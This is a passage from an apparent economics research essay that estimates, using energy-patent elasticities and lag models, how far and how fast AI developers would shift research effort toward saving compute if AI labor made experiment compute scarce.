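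AI labor also runs on chips, which limits how much the value of compute can change relative to that of labor. A developer that can move chips freely will shift them between AI researchers and experiments until an extra chip-hour is equally useful in both. If a chip-hour starts to provide ten times as much research labor, compute becomes ten times as valuable relative to labor, whatever σ is. The 100-fold figure therefore applies only if something stops the developer from moving more chips to experiments.

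Compute would also become scarce gradually, whereas oil prices jumped within months of the 1973 embargo. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes as its baseline that research output per unit of compute, on tasks AI can already do, grows by 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. A tenfold increase would take about 2.5 years at that rate, and about 1 to 5.5 years across the paper's range of 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year.

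### How much effort would shift

Popp estimated a long-run elasticity of 0.354 from US energy patents. If the same elasticity held for compute, a 100-fold rise in its relative price would multiply compute-saving effort by about 5.1 (100^0.354), a tenfold rise by 2.3, and a 3.2-fold rise by 1.5.

These multipliers can produce impossible results. If a developer already spends 20% of its research effort on saving compute, multiplying that share by 5.1 gives 102%. One remedy is to multiply the ratio of compute-saving work to all other work instead, which keeps the share below 100%:

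| Rise in relative price | Effort multiplier | 20% becomes, multiplying the share | 20% becomes, multiplying the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times (σ = 0.5) | 5.1 | 102% | 56% |
| 10 times (σ = 1) | 2.3 | 45% | 36% |
| 3.2 times (σ = 2) | 1.5 | 30% | 27% |

We can't tell from patent data which method is right, because Popp's energy groups together never made up more than a few percent of US patents, and at such small shares the two methods give nearly the same answer.

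The size of the price change is a more serious problem. Energy prices in Popp's data moved by an average of less than 6% a year, whereas a tenfold rise is more than three doublings and a 100-fold rise is nearly seven. The data don't show that each further doubling would have the same effect as a modest increase. The response could weaken as inventors run out of ideas, or strengthen if the shortage threatens the whole business. Patents for some British cotton machinery tripled during the American Civil War, which shows that a severe shortage can produce a large response but doesn't confirm the elasticity.

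Other patent studies widen the range further. Most of their elasticities lie between 0.2 and 0.6, so a tenfold price rise would multiply effort by 1.6 to 4.

The relative price may also be the wrong measure. It suits a choice between saving compute and saving labor, but much AI research aims to make better models. For a choice between saving compute and improving models directly, a closer measure is what an extra unit of compute adds to research. In the example, this rises by a factor of only 2.1 to 3.3, which implies effort multipliers of 1.3 to 1.5, and σ has little effect on the result.

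If σ is above 1, effort might not shift toward saving compute at all. In the simplest version of Acemoglu's model, when labor grows tenfold, the ratio of compute-saving technology to technology that makes labor more productive changes by a factor of 3.2 if σ is 0.5, but by a factor of only 0.1 if σ is 2. The energy estimates are of little use for predicting such a reversal because they describe a case with a low σ, since the economy can't easily replace energy in the short run. So the multiplier of 1.5 at σ = 2 is the least reliable of the three.

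### How long the shift would take

Popp's median lag was 3.7 years (about 44 months), whereas patents for British cotton machinery peaked one to three years after the war began.

Automation could shorten only the parts of the delay spent on work AI can do. Suppose half of the 44 months is thinking and coding, and AI makes that half ten times faster. Those 22 months shrink to 2.2, and the total falls to about 24 months, which is still within the range for the Victorian machine makers.

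The table gives the remaining delay in months. The formula is 44 × (1 − f + f/s), where f is the fraction of the delay that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Thinking and coding as a share of the delay | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37 | 34 | 33 |
| 50% | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| 75% | 22 | 14 | 11 |
| 90% | 18 | 8 | 4 |

The time AI researchers save depends more on how much of the delay is thinking and coding than on how fast they do that work. If thinking and coding make up half of the delay, infinitely fast AI researchers save only two months more than researchers who are ten times faster.

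Half is probably too high for the energy patents. Inventors report that the research behind a patent takes less than two years on average, which is at most roughly half of 44 months. Some of that research was building and testing, which faster coding would not shorten much. Automation also doesn't reduce doubts about whether high prices will last.

Plentiful AI labor could lengthen the half of the lag that AI can't speed up. If ten times as many researchers propose experiments for the same chips, each proposal may wait longer. If that half grew from 22 months to 33, the total lag would be 35 months, and automation would have saved only nine.

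A gradual price rise makes the problem worse. Suppose the relative price of compute rises tenfold over two and a half years in a continuous version of the geometric lag model. With a median lag of 44 months, only about a fifth of the eventual response has happened by the end of the rise, and compute-saving effort is 18% above its original level, compared with an eventual 126%. With a median lag of 24 months, a third has happened and effort is up by about 31%. Even with the shortened lag, most of the adjustment would come after compute had become scarce.

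*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that lags of a few years between an increase in AI research effort and the resulting technological progress would delay a decade of extremely rapid progress but not cancel it. This holds for a lag that occurs once, between AI research and its effects on other technologies. A lag inside the feedback loop has a larger effect because it delays every round of improvement.

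Suppose AI improves at a rate proportional to its current level, fast enough to grow 2.7-fold a year. If the rate is instead proportional to its level two years earlier, growth settles at about 1.5-fold a year. A lag in compute-saving research would slow growth in this way only to the extent that each round of progress had to wait for new ways to save compute.

### Why AI research might respond faster

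New research methods are mostly software, so developers could avoid the slow replacement of equipment that delays energy savings. If one team improves a program that every team uses, the saving can reach all of their experiments within days. Popp assumed in ENTICE that a new technology is immediately available worldwide, and recognized that this was unrealistic between countries. The assumption is more realistic within a single company, but adoption between competing companies depends on what they publish and how quickly others copy it.

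AI models that do research may also change fields more easily than energy inventors, most of whom stay in one specialty. A developer could assign thousands of copies of one model to compute-saving research without any of them giving up expertise built over a career. This helps only if the model is good at the new work.

Developers should also have a stronger incentive to find savings than energy inventors, who usually captured only part of the value of their ideas. A developer pays for its own experiments and decides what its researchers work on, so it keeps most of the savings.

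Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run more efficiently, and less with designing new models. The same division probably applies to compute-saving research. A faster version of a program is easy to check because it should give the same output in less time. A method for predicting the results of a large training run from small ones is much harder to check, because someone eventually has to do the large run.

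### Why AI research might respond more slowly

Testing new methods for saving compute also uses scarce compute. Suppose a team uses 100,000 chip-hours a month on experiments, and a new way to predict large runs would save 30% of that. If testing the method takes 90,000 chip-hours, the savings make up for the test in three months. If only one method in four works, the team uses 360,000 chip-hours on tests for each success and needs a year to recover them. Like the economy in ENTICE, the team is worse off before it benefits.

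Internal quotas can hide the cost of compute. A team that loses any chip-hours it doesn't use has little reason to save them, even if another team would gain a great deal from them. Letting teams trade chip-hours in an internal market would give them a stronger reason to save compute, much as appliance labels may have strengthened the response to energy prices.

A shortage may also look temporary. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow elevenfold over a 24-month delay and about 80-fold over 44 months. A manager who expects this may prefer to wait for new chips rather than start a two-year project to reduce how many are needed. But the shortage may persist even as supply grows, because developers may use the new chips for larger models and to serve more users.

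AI researchers have already made some of the easiest compute savings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Neither saving can be repeated, so compute-saving research may face the same diminishing returns as energy research.

Other savings have a fixed limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the programs that do a chip's calculations are 50% efficient, their efficiency can at most double. Progress can also stall when AI improves only part of a process. If 60% of an experiment's compute goes to one step and AI cuts that step's compute by a factor of ten, the total falls by 54%. Eliminating the step's compute entirely would save only 60%, because the rest of the experiment would use as much compute as before.

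Developers would probably find ways to save compute in ordinary code quickly, but take longer to find better ways to learn from small runs. Learning more from small runs matters more if research depends on experiments near the size of the largest models, because a developer may use the compute saved by faster code to make those models larger.

### From redirected effort to compute saved

How much compute extra research effort saves depends on the return to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. If compute-saving research had the same return, permanently multiplying research effort by m would eventually reduce the compute needed for an experiment to m^(−r) of what it would otherwise have been.

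| Effort multiplier | Saving if r = 0.45 | Saving if r = 1.07 | Saving if r = 2.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17% | 35% | 64% |
| 2.3 | 31% | 58% | 87% |
| 5.1 | 52% | 83% | 98% |

The return to research, r, is at least as uncertain as the size of the shift. If effort is multiplied by 2.3, the saving ranges from less than a third to almost nine tenths, depending on r. The estimate of r is also a rough proxy, because it describes the compute needed to run AI models rather than experiments. These savings would add to the existing trend and would take time to build up after the effort had shifted.

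A developer would probably use the saved compute to run more experiments, so its total compute use might not fall. A 58% saving would let it run about 2.4 times as many experiments on the same chips. With ten times as much research labor, it would have about a quarter as many experiments per researcher as before.

A single large saving would not remove the bottleneck permanently. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed value of x, their measure of how much researchers can learn from small runs, does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion, even if x is large. When labor and experiments are complements, a higher x raises the limit on research effort, but AI labor eventually reaches the new limit too. Researchers would have to keep finding better experimental methods, and diminishing returns make each one harder to find.

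### What developers could measure

Each part of the calculation needs its own data, and developers probably already have much of it.

| Quantity | Useful observation |
|---|---|
| Scarcity of experiment compute | Prices in an internal market for chip-hours, or how long experiments wait for chips |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Progress of teams that receive random amounts of AI labor and compute |
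| Shift in effort | Share of staff time, AI labor and compute spent on compute-saving methods, month by month |
| Delay | Dates when each project began, first ran an experiment, passed its tests and came into use |
| Part of the delay that AI can shorten | Time spent thinking, coding, waiting for chips and running experiments |
| Compute saved | Chip-hours needed to answer a standard set of research questions each year |
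| Learning from small runs, x | Errors in predicting large runs from small ones, by the size of the small runs |

Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing human labor with AI labor to make randomized experiments cheaper. They also show that, if a developer minimizes its costs, an input's share of research spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. A developer could therefore learn something about the value of experiments from its accounts. If experiment compute becomes more expensive relative to labor and its share of spending rises, σ is probably below 1.

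Anthropic may already have a starting point for measuring how much effort goes into saving compute. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a catalog of the company's model R&D divides the work into 378 categories, weighted by staff time. The published version gives only totals. If some categories cover compute-saving methods, changes in their share of staff time would show whether effort was shifting toward those methods.

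The 38% rise in the H100 contract price from October 2025 to March 2026 is probably too small to test the calculation. Popp's estimates imply that a lasting rise of that size would eventually increase compute-saving effort by about 12%, but by only 2% in the first year, and no one could distinguish a 2% increase from ordinary changes in research plans. A developer could learn more by halving the experiment compute of some teams, leaving similar teams alone, and comparing what the two groups work on over the next two years.
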